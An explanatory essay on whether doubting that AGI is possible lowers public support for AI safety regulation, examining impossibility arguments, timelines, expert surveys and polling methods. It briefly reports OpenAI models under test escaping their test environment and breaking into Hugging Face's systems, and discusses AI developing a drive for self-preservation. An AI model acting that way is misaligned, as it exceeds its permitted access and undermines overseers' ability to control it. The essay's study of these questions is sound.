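# How belief that AGI is impossible shapes public support for AI safety regulation

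## AGI, AI safety regulation and opinion polls

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do all or nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people can. Several companies are trying to build it, and some of their executives think they already have. Many members of the public think nobody ever will, or dismiss the subject as company hype. Governments are deciding how strictly to regulate AI, and people on both sides of that debate tend to assume that anyone who doubts AGI will see less need for safety rules. That assumption is plausible, but finding its weak points takes some background on the technology, the rules and the polls.

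### AGI, superintelligence and timelines

There is no agreed definition of AGI. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines it in its charter as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, quote that wording as evidence that definitions tend to suit the organisations trying to build AGI. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a well-educated adult as the standard, divides human cognition into ten domains, such as reasoning and memory, and adapts psychological tests to score AI models on each. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which presents a regular survey of AI experts and skilled forecasters, sets a much higher bar. It requires AGI to beat a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks,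 at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

Differences in definition move forecasts by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Surveys of the public may give respondents less guidance. The survey behind the Sentience Institute's *AI Policy Insights from the AIMS Survey* used the term AGI without defining it. *When Will AI Transform Society?* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza, 2025) asked Swedes about computers and robots that could do all types of jobs as well as humans. That includes manual jobs such as plumbing as well as office jobs such as accountancy, and respondents who answered "never" may have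 been thinking of the manual ones.

The lack of an agreed definition also helps to explain why some people say AGI is impossible, some say it is decades away and others say it is already here. When OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, publicly agreed (Fox Business, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*). The AI critic Gary Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" (Forrester, *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*).

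Superintelligence is AI that goes beyond AGI and far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Many researchers expect it to follow AGI, because an AI that can do all intellectual work can also do AI research. It could help build a better successor, which could then do the same thing faster, in a loop researchers call recursive self-improvement. The most serious fear about AI, that people will permanently lose control of it, is mostly about superintelligence.

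As of December 2026, the leading models work as agents, operating software, writing and running code, and carrying out long tasks without a person directing each step. GPT-6 Astra can lay out a circuit board and draft a tax return, and it helped improve a mathematical result on the gaps between prime numbers, Axios reported. OpenAI also rates it as potentially able to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected computer systems. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, tracks progress by how long the tasks a model can complete would take a human. On its original chart, that time doubled every four months, and METR has since added much longer tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In METR's own account, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026)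 warn that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The models do best where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, and worse on work that requires judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee.

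A timeline is a person's estimate of when AGI or superintelligence will arrive. Forecasters usually state it as a probability, and the median is the year by which they think the chance reaches one half. A median year can be conditional on AGI arriving at all, in which case it leaves out the chance that AGI doesn't arrive. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, asked in April and May 2026, gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The experts' median year was 2050, assuming that this happens. Half of 80% is 40%, so the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is roughly 40%.

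Others expect AGI far sooner. METR estimated in November that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, with AI itself responsible for most of the speed-up. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecasts earlier mainly because of this estimate, and now put the chance that AI can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. However, METR (2026) thought it unlikely, though it was not certain, that Claude Mythos 5.2, the single model it had tested that autumn, could fully automate AI research. Recent history has so far favoured the faster forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress and found that both expert forecasters and the general public had underestimated its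 pace.

Doubters, then, are a mixed group. Some think AGI will never exist, some put it decades away, and some think mainly that companies exaggerate.

### What AI safety regulation covers

AI safety regulation means rules intended to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through accident, misuse or loss of human control. These rules vary widely, and people who support some of them may oppose others.

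Testing rules are among the milder kinds of AI safety regulation. METR examined Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release under an unpaid agreement with Anthropic, which had the chance to review and edit METR's summary. A testing law could require an outside examination before release and give the company no say in the summary's wording. A reporting rule would give developers a deadline for telling the government about safety incidents. In July 2026, for example, the public learned that OpenAI models under test had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm its product does even if nobody can prove negligence.

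Other rules affect the pace of development. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked Americans about requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slows development. A pause goes further. In 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, called for a six-month pause in training any model more powerful than GPT-4, the leading model of the time. Bans are the strictest option. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced a bill in the US Congress to ban artificial superintelligence, which *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change* (Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues, 2026) mentions as one of the responses to this year's warnings.

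A respondent who tells a pollster that they support "AI regulation" may have any of these in mind.

### How to read the polls

A poll's topline is its overall result. In autumn 2026, for example, 64% of Americans told AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research organisation NORC, that AI was developing too fast. A crosstab breaks a result down by the answers to another question. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that about three-quarters of Democrats gave that answer, but only about half of Republicans. Party is a standard category for crosstabs, and the tables in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also break answers down by age and use of AI. Finding out whether people who doubt that AGI is possible want less regulation requires a crosstab of support for a rule by belief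 about AGI.

Crosstabs are also less precise than results for the full sample, because each group has fewer people. For a simple random sample, the margin of error in percentage points is at most about 98 divided by the square root of the number of respondents, which is 3 points for 1,000 people and 10 points for 100. Margins in real polls are somewhat wider. AP-NORC (2026) reported a margin of 3.7 points for all 1,165 adults in its July poll and 8.2 points for the 256 who leaned towards neither main party. If one respondent in ten thinks AGI is impossible, a poll of 1,000 people includes 100 of them, and their support for a rule has to differ from everyone else's by more than about 10 points before one can rule out chance with much confidence.

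Poll results also depend on how the pollster finds respondents. In a probability sample, the pollster draws people at random, so that each has a known chance of selection. AP-NORC's *Survey Methodology* (2026) describes such a panel, for which NORC selects households at random and contacts them by mail, email, telephone and in person. An opt-in sample consists of people who signed up to take surveys, usually online and for a small reward. The pollster weights their answers so that the sample matches the population on traits such as age and education. Weighting cannot correct for unmeasured traits, however, and people who like online surveys may well see AI differently from people who avoid them. Random samples also have gaps, because not everyone who is invited responds. Fors Connolly and colleagues invited 4,046 randomly chosen Swedes, and about a quarter responded.

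The wording of a poll question can shift the result as much as sampling can. When the Sentience Institute asked Americans whether they supported regulation that slows AI down, 71% did, but when it asked whether they opposed it, 37% did, for a total of 108%.

Survey experiments make use of this sensitivity by giving randomly chosen groups different texts and then asking them all the same questions. Because the groups are random, a difference in their answers larger than chance would produce must come from the texts. Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang ran such an experiment with 2,440 US adults, summarised by UC Merced (2025). Some participants read that AI would cause job losses by 2026, others by 2030 or 2060, and a control group read none of these timelines. It takes an experiment, or something close to one, to show that changing what people expect changes what they support, because a crosstab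 can show only that doubt about AGI and opposition to regulation occur in the same people.

### The argument that links doubt to regulation

The common assumption about AGI and regulation comes down to a short argument:

1. Many people think that AGI is impossible, or that talk of it is hype.
2. People support AI safety regulation because they expect AGI.
3. So doubt about AGI lowers support for regulation, and changing the belief would change the support.

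People with opposite aims assume that belief in AGI increases support for AI regulation. The Sentience Institute, which favours strong measures, wrote that if people expect AGI or superintelligence within five years, policymakers should expect more public support for AI legislation. The Internet Governance Project's *Did AGI Write This Paper* (2024) traces the urgency around AI governance to the belief that AGI could lead to human extinction, which the project's director, Milton Mueller, sets out to refute. Fors Connolly and colleagues worry that societies might invest too little in long-term safety if the public thinks transformative AI is unlikely.

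Step 2 depends on the word "because". A person can have several reasons for wanting a rule, and may still want it after losing one of them. Someone may want companies to report break-ins by AI agents because of break-ins that have already happened, whether or not they believe AGI is possible. Sarma and colleagues make the related point that AI could become dangerous in areas such as cybersecurity and biology before it is general by anyone's definition. Step 2 looks much more plausible for a ban on superintelligence, since it is hard to see why anyone would want to ban something they think can never exist. Step 2 may therefore hold for some rules and fail for others, and a poll about "regulation" in general will not distinguish between them.

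Views on regulation could also shape beliefs about AGI. A person who already dislikes regulation has a motive to call AGI hype, and changing their mind about AGI would then do little to change their views on regulation. Or a third attitude could influence both. Distrust of technology companies, for instance, might make people doubt the companies' promises and also want the government to watch them, in which case people who doubt AGI would support regulation more than others do.

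Two hypothetical voters, Marta and Joel, both think AGI is hype but disagree sharply about regulation. Marta wants no new rules because she thinks the danger is imaginary, so a law against it would only bring costs, which large companies could bear more easily than their small competitors. Joel works in a hospital that bought an AI system because it was promised to be nearly as good as a doctor, but it wasn't. He wants strict rules for companies that oversell their products, with tests to back up every claim and penalties for false ones.

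Some published writers hold views similar to Joel's. Salvaggio (2025), in *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, thinks the evidence that AGI is coming is flimsy and argues that believing it is coming is a risk, because it leads people to trust brittle systems too much. He would like the safety analysis of any publicly used AI system to cover the social effects of its design. Bode (2026), in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, dismisses the talk of doom and complains that American regulators no longer function.

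Two hypothetical voters, Marta and Joel, both think AGI is hype. Marta opposes safety rules mainly for that reason, while Joel supports strict rules partly because he thinks AI companies are overselling. A poll that asked only whether AGI is hype would group them together. If the doubters were split equally between people like Marta and people like Joel, half of them would support strict rules. If half of the people who expect AGI also supported strict rules, the crosstab would show no difference between believers and doubters, even though doubt had moved Marta and Joel in opposite directions. If new evidence then convinced both of them that AGI was close, Marta would lose her main reason for opposing safety rules. Joel might start to worry about superintelligence and ask for a pause, but he would also have less reason to think the companies were overselling, so his support for the rules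 he originally wanted could fall.

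## What people mean when they doubt AGI

Marta and Joel would both tell a pollster that AGI is hype, but people who say that may hold any of several beliefs. These beliefs have different consequences, and a person can easily hold one without the others.

### Three kinds of doubt, and no opinion

People who believe AGI is impossible have little reason to fear superintelligence. They may still worry a great deal about existing AI, because biased hiring software and AI-assisted hacking do damage without matching a human at everything. They also don't necessarily distrust AI companies. For example, Jobst Landgrebe, who co-wrote a book arguing that AGI is mathematically impossible, founded an AI company.

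People with the long-timeline view think AGI is possible but decades away. They may see the danger as real but distant, and how much it matters to them today depends on how long they think preparation will take and how sure they are of the date. Someone whose best guess is 2060 may still see a one-in-ten chance of AGI by 2035, which is a lot if human extinction is at stake. People with this view expect AGI later than AI companies do, but they can attribute the difference to the companies' optimism rather than dishonesty. The long-timeline view is compatible with any opinion about AI's present harms.

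The hype view is mostly a belief that companies exaggerate what AI can do or will soon do. It goes with low trust, and it gives people like Joel a direct reason to worry about present harm. It implies very little about the long run, because a company that overstates what its model can do this year may only be a decade early. Internet companies made wild claims in the 1990s, and the internet still changed most office work. So a person can hold the hype view and still think AGI is possible, even likely within their lifetime.

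Other people have no opinion. They may never have thought about AGI, or may not know the term. A poll without a "don't know" option will wrongly count some of them as doubters. A parent who has never heard of AGI may still have firm opinions about the chatbot their child uses.

### The argument from complex systems

The impossibility belief has a technical literature behind it. Landgrebe and Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2023), argue that mathematics rules out AGI forever, and not just with today's technology. They think no machine will ever have even the general intelligence of a crow. Slightly simplified, their argument runs:

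1. AGI requires technology at least as intelligent as a human being.
2. The only way to engineer such technology is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
3. Emulating a system requires a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
4. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
5. The human brain and nervous system are a complex system.
6. So AGI is impossible.

"Complex" here is a technical term for a system in which so many parts interact, and so much depends on the system's history, that no equations can predict its behaviour well enough to build technology on. Turbulence in fluids is one of their examples. They compare AGI to a perpetual motion machine, and think that getting around premise 4 would take a bigger advance than the invention of calculus. They also conclude that superintelligence is impossible, since only an AGI could build a machine smarter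 than itself, and they tell the reader to relax.

In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, Rapaport (2024), a computer scientist at the same university as Smith, disputes most of these steps. Rapaport thinks premise 2 is too strict, because an AI has to do what the brain does, but not in the same way. Human intelligence also varies, and an AGI would only need to fall within its range. Premise 3 requires a precision that people don't have. A self-driving car, for example, only has to have fewer serious accidents than human drivers do. On premise 4, Landgrebe and Smith show at most that no known mathematics is enough. They often write "known" or "existing" themselves, which leaves room for methods that nobody has invented yet. Rapaport adds that the textbook they rely on for their account of complex systems describes such systems as algorithmic.

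Recent AI weakens premise 2 the most, because developers made GPT-6 Astra as capable as it is without building a predictive model of a brain. It also weakens the book's treatment of language. One section is titled "Why conversation machines are doomed to fail", but models now hold long conversations on almost any subject. Landgrebe and Smith hold that mastery of language is both necessary and sufficient for AGI. So either models have come close to mastering language, in which case AGI should be close as well, or mastering language takes more than conversing in text. Landgrebe and Smith could take the second option. One of their examples is knowing how long to pause in a conversation, which depends on the occasion, the mood and the other person's status.

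The argument now gives much less reason than it seemed to in 2023 for thinking that AI can't match people at the remaining intellectual tasks. But none of this proves that AGI is possible, because no AI has yet matched people at all intellectual work, and success at many tasks doesn't guarantee success at the rest.

### The argument from having no body

In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that computers cannot acquire general intelligence because they have no body, childhood or culture. Landgrebe and Smith cite a 2020 paper by Ragnar Fjelland as a sign that one of Dreyfus's ideas is having a mild revival. Fjelland takes the argument further in *Computers will not acquire general intelligence* (2024). He argues that general intelligence requires telling a thing apart from its representation, and reality from appearance, which only something in the world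 can do. He concludes that because a computer isn't in the world, it will never be generally intelligent, and chatbots will always be unreliable.

Fjelland also reports the standard reply to Dreyfus. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote a leading AI textbook, think Dreyfus's objections apply to the programs of his time, which followed logical rules and did not learn. Fjelland answers that ChatGPT has the weaknesses Dreyfus pointed out fifty years ago.

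The AI agents of 2026 only partly fit either account. They act on computers, observe the results and correct their course, which is a kind of contact with the world, and they developed this ability without a body or a childhood. But they are still worst at work that requires judgment, which is roughly where Dreyfus would have expected them to struggle. Dreyfus's argument also has a gap that no test result can fill, because even if living a human life requires a body, doing tax law or mathematics may not.

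Fjelland accepts that AGI is impossible but thinks people should still worry about propaganda, surveillance, automated jobs and the loss of human skills. In 1995, for example, the crew of the passenger ship *Royal Majesty* trusted a satellite navigation system whose antenna had come out of position. They sailed for about thirty hours without noticing that they were off course, and ran onto a sandbar. Fjelland suggests that Landgrebe and Smith could easily fix their book by changing the title and removing the last page and the subtitle, *Artificial Intelligence without Fear*.

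### The argument from computational complexity

A third argument comes from theoretical computer science. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) accept that human thought may be a form of computation, so that a machine with human-like thinking is possible in principle. But they claim to have proved that nobody can build such a machine in practice by training it on examples of human behaviour.

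They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has perfect data and can use any learning method, present or future. The data consist of pairs, each with a situation *s* and something a human might do in it. Ingenia has to find a program *A*, below some maximum length, that behaves like a human slightly more often than chance would allow. Let *B* be the set of all possible behaviours and *Bₛ* the smaller set that humans might display in situation *s*. A program that picked behaviours at random would choose a human-like one with probability |*Bₛ*|/|*B*|. Ingenia's program has to satisfy

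Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *Bₛ*] ≥ |*Bₛ*|/|*B*| + ε(*n*)

where *n* measures how complex the situations are. The margin ε(*n*) can be tiny and can shrink as *n* grows, provided that it doesn't shrink too fast. Ingenia doesn't even have to succeed every time, only with some probability that isn't negligible.

The proof works by contradiction, using another problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone gives you a source of data and promises that either a short, efficient program can predict the data perfectly or no short program can do noticeably better than a coin toss. You have to work out which is true. Earlier work by the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara implies that no method can do this in a practical amount of time. Now suppose Ingenia had a practical learning method. You could run it on the data and test the resulting program on fresh examples. If the program beat chance, you would know that a perfect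 program exists, and if it didn't, you would know that none does. This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance in a practical amount of time, which Hirahara's work implies is impossible, so Ingenia can't have such a method.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy" that seems human in casual tests but fails in a vast number of situations.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a gap in the proof. Ingenia's method only has to work on human behaviour, but the proof applies it to data from Perfect-vs-Chance, which can be almost anything a computer can generate, including data scrambled by a cryptographic function. Human behaviour has far more structure. People's chess moves, for instance, follow the rules of chess. A method could therefore learn human behaviour well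 but fail on scrambled data, in which case it would not help with Perfect-vs-Chance and the proof would not reach its contradiction.

Guerzhoy points out that if the proof worked, it would also rule out things machines can already do. One could replace human behaviour with the labelled photographs in ImageNet and "prove" that no machine can learn to classify them, which neural networks did years ago. One could even "prove" that no machine can learn to tell dark pictures from bright ones. Guerzhoy doesn't claim that AGI is feasible. Repairing the proof would require, among other things, a precise mathematical definition of human-like behaviour, which van Rooij and colleagues do not give.

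New AI models cannot refute the theorem directly, because it concerns how the computation needed for learning grows as situations get more complex, and van Rooij and colleagues expected impressive-looking systems anyway. But the theorem's bar for success is only slightly better than chance, and language models predict human text far better than that. This is some evidence that human behaviour, at least in writing, has the kind of structure that machines can learn. The theorem is also about human-like AI, and AGI does not have to be human-like. An AI that did every intellectual job well but made mistakes no human would make might still count as AGI, and it might be dangerous.

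### AI as normal technology

Many people who find talk of AGI overblown do not think AGI is impossible. For example, in a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor wrote that they expect AI to transform the economy the way electricity did, and about as slowly.

Their forecast rests on separating the invention of AI methods, such as large language models, from the steps that follow. Companies have to turn the methods into products, people have to start using the products, and organisations have to reorganise around them. Something different slows each step. Products have to be reliable, and a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in its developer's tests missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Habits also change slowly. In August 2024, 40% of US adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most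 3.5% of work hours. Reorganisation takes longest. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central power station, until their owners redesigned the buildings around production lines.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on the essay, Narayanan says that AI's transformative effects will unfold over decades. The slides cite the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 claim that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Forecasters now expect radiology to grow for decades.

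Narayanan and Kapoor call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized". They also think that AGI, if it means AI that can do all economically valuable tasks, will keep receding, because people will move on to new tasks as machines take over the old ones. But they expect AI far more advanced than that of 2025, and admit that they don't know what comes after it. In *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, a blog post about a debate between Kapoor and the forecaster Eli Lifland, dkalish reads them as rejecting a sudden leap to superintelligence in the next few years, not necessarily superintelligence itself. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the systems they describe would be AGI or very close to it, and hardly "normal". That seems a fair complaint about the name, but a very strange technology can still spread slowly, as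 they forecast.

This is a long-timeline view more about AI's effects than its abilities. It overlaps with the hype view, since Narayanan and Kapoor blame much of the hype on people who mistake test scores for usefulness. For example, GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, but a lawyer's job is not to answer bar exam questions.

Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument holds however fast AI methods improve, so the rapid progress of 2025 and 2026 doesn't refute it. AI's performance in the workplace is a better test, and the models' failure in Hong's trial fits their forecast. The break-in at Hugging Face fits less well, because Narayanan and Kapoor expect the risks of AI to come mainly from its deployment, and the OpenAI models that broke in were still being tested.

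### The hype view in print

Emily Bender, a linguist, and Alex Hanna, a sociologist, present the hype view in their book *The AI Con* (2025), whose subtitle includes the phrase "How to Fight Big Tech's Hype". Bender's doubts predate ChatGPT. In 2020 she and Alexander Koller granted that AI was climbing quickly but asked whether it was climbing "the right hill", a question that van Rooij and colleagues quote with approval.

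The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* focuses on money. It describes today's chatbots as brilliant marketing that companies use as proof that much bigger advances are coming soon. It also cites a reported agreement in which OpenAI and Microsoft defined AGI as AI that can create $100 billion in profits. Because that definition depends on profit, a mediocre product could qualify if enough people bought it, and a machine smarter than any human could fall short if a competitor sold a cheaper one.

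The agreement supports Hanna and Bender's point about self-serving definitions, but it is poor evidence about what AI can do. A company with a motive to exaggerate may still be telling the truth, and outsiders can underestimate AI, as Todd found.

### Why specialists disagree

Specialists also disagree about the danger, and not only because they have different timelines. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with experience in machine learning, most of them academics. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. Field defined AGI as AI that does better scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. The survey's percentages are a rough guide at best, because only about one in ten of the people Field emailed took part and most of the safety researchers came from the fellowship programme that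 funded the study.

Among respondents, 42% agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about, and only 27% thought that existing machine learning methods can produce it. Yet 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. If the same people answered the questions about distance and catastrophic risks, at least 19% must have agreed with both statements, because the two shares add up to 119%. One respondent thought that neural networks could never produce AGI, but that people could certainly use AI in the wrong places, such as in direct control of a vehicle.

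Field found that the answers clustered into two outlooks. Some experts see AI as a controllable tool, and expect that future systems will have no goals of their own and that people can always switch them off. Others see it as a potentially uncontrollable agent that will develop a drive to preserve itself. Timelines were only loosely connected to these views. Thinking AGI too far away to worry about had a correlation of 0.33 with thinking that people overstate the catastrophic risks, where 1 would mean the two always went together. Thinking AGI too far away did not correlate significantly with wanting people to build it soon, although a sample this small could easily miss a modest correlation.

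According to Field, some of the scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with AI safety research. One test of familiarity was whether experts knew of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals will tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Of the experts, 21% knew the concept at least fairly well, though the abstract wrongly gives this as the share who had heard of it. Experts who knew it better were less likely to believe that people can always turn AI off, but not significantly less likely to think AGI is too far away.

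The explanation may be right, but the causation could easily be reversed, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. Field also gave each expert one of four short texts. Three contained warnings about advanced technology, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI. None changed opinions by a clear margin. The texts were only a few pages long, but if ignorance were the main cause of doubt, we might expect them to have had a bigger effect.

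### Hard cases

Greg Brockman and Jensen Huang think AGI has arrived. A person can agree with them and still consider this AGI "just barely competent", in the words of a Forrester headline. Someone with such a low standard for AGI may expect little more from AI, and may fear superintelligence no more than Landgrebe does. A poll that asked when AGI will arrive would group this person with people who expect to lose control of AI within two years.

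Other people are sure that machines understand nothing and still fear losing control of them. These beliefs are consistent, because a chess program can beat a grandmaster without understanding chess, and an AI agent may need no understanding to break into a server. Whether these people count as doubters depends on the definition of AGI. Landgrebe and Smith describe advocates of AGI as hoping to reproduce consciousness, feelings and a will as well as reasoning. Someone who denies that machines can understand anything will probably call AGI in that sense impossible, but may expect it by 2030 if it only means doing intellectual work as well as people do. Fjelland, whose fears are milder, expects no robot uprising but worries that people will leave their judgment to machines until they have lost the skill to take over again.

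People who reject the word AGI as meaningless are the hardest to classify. If the word has no meaning, they can't consistently say that AGI is impossible or that it is near. Many of them hold the hype view, because they think the vagueness benefits the companies. But someone could refuse to use the word and still expect AI to do most office work by 2030, which is a more aggressive forecast than most believers in AGI would make. A pollster would learn more from them by leaving the word out and asking, for example, whether AI will be able within five years to run a hacking campaign without human help.

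## How many people doubt AGI, and why polls disagree

In 2024, 72% of respondents to a Swedish survey said that AI would never do every job as well as humans can. A year later, about half of the respondents to an American poll expected AI to match human experts within two years, and very few thought it never would. Swedes and Americans may see AI differently, but probably not differently enough to explain the whole gap. Much of it arises because the pollsters asked about different things and offered different answer choices.

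### The Swedish survey

Fors Connolly and colleagues collected 1,026 responses online and on paper between June and October 2024. They asked whether AI would lead to each of six developments. Respondents answered "will" or "will not", and those who answered "will" also chose a time, from less than a year to more than 20 years. The table groups those times into ranges and gives the share of respondents who chose each range.

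| Development | Within 10 years | Later | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major medical breakthroughs | 57.3% | 25.3% | 17.4% |
| Major increase in unemployment | 27.8% | 13.1% | 59.1% |
| Major improvement in living standards | 20.2% | 20.1% | 59.7% |
| Major deterioration of democracy | 27.8% | 10.9% | 61.3% |
| Superintelligence that humans cannot control | 9.5% | 24.5% | 66.1% |
| Computers or robots that do all jobs as well as humans | 13.1% | 15.2% | 71.6% |

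The question about jobs comes closest to AGI. On these figures, the belief that AGI is impossible is very common in Sweden, and the belief that it is possible but far off is rare. Only 5% of respondents thought that machines would do all jobs but that this was more than 20 years away.

Both impressions are largely due to the questionnaire's format. It had no answer labelled "never". The question asked about "the future", and Fors Connolly and colleagues counted the answer "will not" as "never". People who meant "not in my lifetime" or "probably not" had no better box to tick, and neither did people with no idea. Those with no idea could leave the question blank, but only 88 of the 1,026 respondents are missing from the result on jobs, so some of them probably guessed. "Will not" is a natural guess for someone who has never seen a robot do a job like repairing a boiler.

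The wording also set a very high bar by including manual jobs, and Fors Connolly and colleagues accept that it may have made their respondents more sceptical.

In the bottom two rows of the table, more respondents expected uncontrollable superintelligence (33.9%) than expected machines that can do all jobs (28.4%), even though an AI far smarter than people should be able to do their work. At least roughly one in twenty respondents must therefore have expected the superintelligence but not the machines that can do all jobs.

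Those respondents may have been consistent, because a superintelligence might take over the world's computer networks and still be unable to lay bricks. The two questions also bring different things to mind. A question about "all types of jobs" prompts people to think of their own job and what a machine would get wrong in it, while a question about superintelligent machines that escape control may remind them of films about such machines.

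Fors Connolly and colleagues also used a statistical method to sort respondents into three groups with similar patterns of answers. They left out the question about AI doing all jobs, because that outcome is neither clearly good nor clearly bad. The largest group, 47% of respondents, were optimists. Nearly all of them expected medical breakthroughs and 60% expected better living standards, but only 11% expected uncontrollable superintelligence. Another 42% were ambivalent. Most of them also expected medical breakthroughs, but about two-thirds expected uncontrollable superintelligence, and slightly more expected mass unemployment and damage to democracy. The remaining 11% were sceptics who expected little from AI, good or bad. Only a third of them expected medical breakthroughs, and none expected better living standards.

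People with higher education had 2.6 times the odds of being optimists rather than sceptics, and people who rated their own knowledge of AI as good had 2.8 times the odds.

The group sizes imply that optimists, who expect a lot from AI, make up about three-fifths of those who rejected uncontrollable superintelligence. Many of them may have been rejecting the word "uncontrollable", because someone who expects a controllable superintelligence had to answer "will not". So the 66% in the table is a poor estimate of how many Swedes think superintelligence is impossible.

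### American polls that find little doubt

The American poll came from the Future of Life Institute, the group behind the 2023 call for a pause. *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 49% of 2,000 US adults expected "expert-level" AI within two years, and the same share expected "superhuman" AI within five. The firm Bryson Gillette did the fieldwork in September and October 2025.

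The pollsters defined expert-level AI as AI that works on its own and performs as well as skilled human experts "across a wide range of tasks", such as running research projects and analysing legal cases. That is an easier standard to meet than doing all jobs, and none of the examples involves manual labour. The possible answers ranged from "already exists" to "never" and included "not sure". "Very few" respondents chose "never", according to Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the full report on the poll.

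However, respondents had first read a description of the technology that named Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as companies "actively working" on expert-level AI. A second description added that many AI researchers think superhuman AI could follow within months or even weeks. Both statements are fair, but they probably made people who were new to the subject less likely to answer "never".

In the same poll, respondents expressed more doubt on another question, about how advanced AI would be developed. Fifteen percent thought something would prevent expert-level AI, and 23% thought something would prevent superhuman AI. Even these figures probably overstate the belief that AGI is impossible, because Bryson Gillette counted prevention by governments together with technical obstacles.

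Whether doubters knew less about AI depended on how knowledge was measured. Bryson Gillette tested respondents on what AI can already do. Of those with low scores, 26% thought something would prevent expert-level AI, compared with 8% of those with high scores. But 25% of people who described their own knowledge as advanced or expert also thought so. The test result is partly circular, because a person who underestimates today's AI gets a low score and will naturally expect less from future AI.

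In the Sentience Institute's 2023 survey, the median estimates were two years until AGI, five until "human-level" AI and five until superintelligence. These figures seem to leave even less room for doubt, but respondents got no definitions, and this affected their answers. The median for AGI was three years earlier than for human-level AI, although the two terms usually mean much the same. Respondents may have thought "general" was a lower bar than "human-level".

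The institute does not explain in its summary how it treated people who thought AGI would never come, and the median alone does not show how many there were. If, for example, 30% of respondents thought so and the institute left them out of the calculation, then half of the remaining 70%, or 35% of the whole sample, expected AGI within two years. If the institute instead counted "never" as a very late date, at least half of all respondents expected AGI within two years.

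An older survey avoids this problem by asking for probabilities. In 2018 Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe asked 2,000 Americans how likely it was that machines would do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human. The median answers were 54% by 2028, 70% by 2038 and 88% by 2068, according to *High-level machine intelligence*, a chapter of the 2019 report from GovAI, an AI governance research group. The survey didn't offer "never" as an answer, but the median answer for 2068 left a 12% chance that such machines would arrive later or never. The 195 respondents with degrees in computer science or engineering were more doubtful, with a median of 73% for 2068.

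Asking for probabilities also has a weakness, because many people write a number near 50% to mean that they have no idea. The median of 54% for 2028 may partly reflect such answers.

### When a quarter of respondents contradict themselves

Yahoo/YouGov (2025), an October poll of 1,770 US adults, shows that a single headline figure can mean little. Respondents rated how likely five predictions about AI were to come true "at some point in the future". While 61% thought it very or somewhat likely that AI "will continue to improve, but it will never surpass human intelligence", 63% thought it likely that AI will become so intellectually advanced that humans can't control it.

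The two shares add up to 124%, so at least 24% of respondents must have called both predictions likely. The overlap could be as high as 61%.

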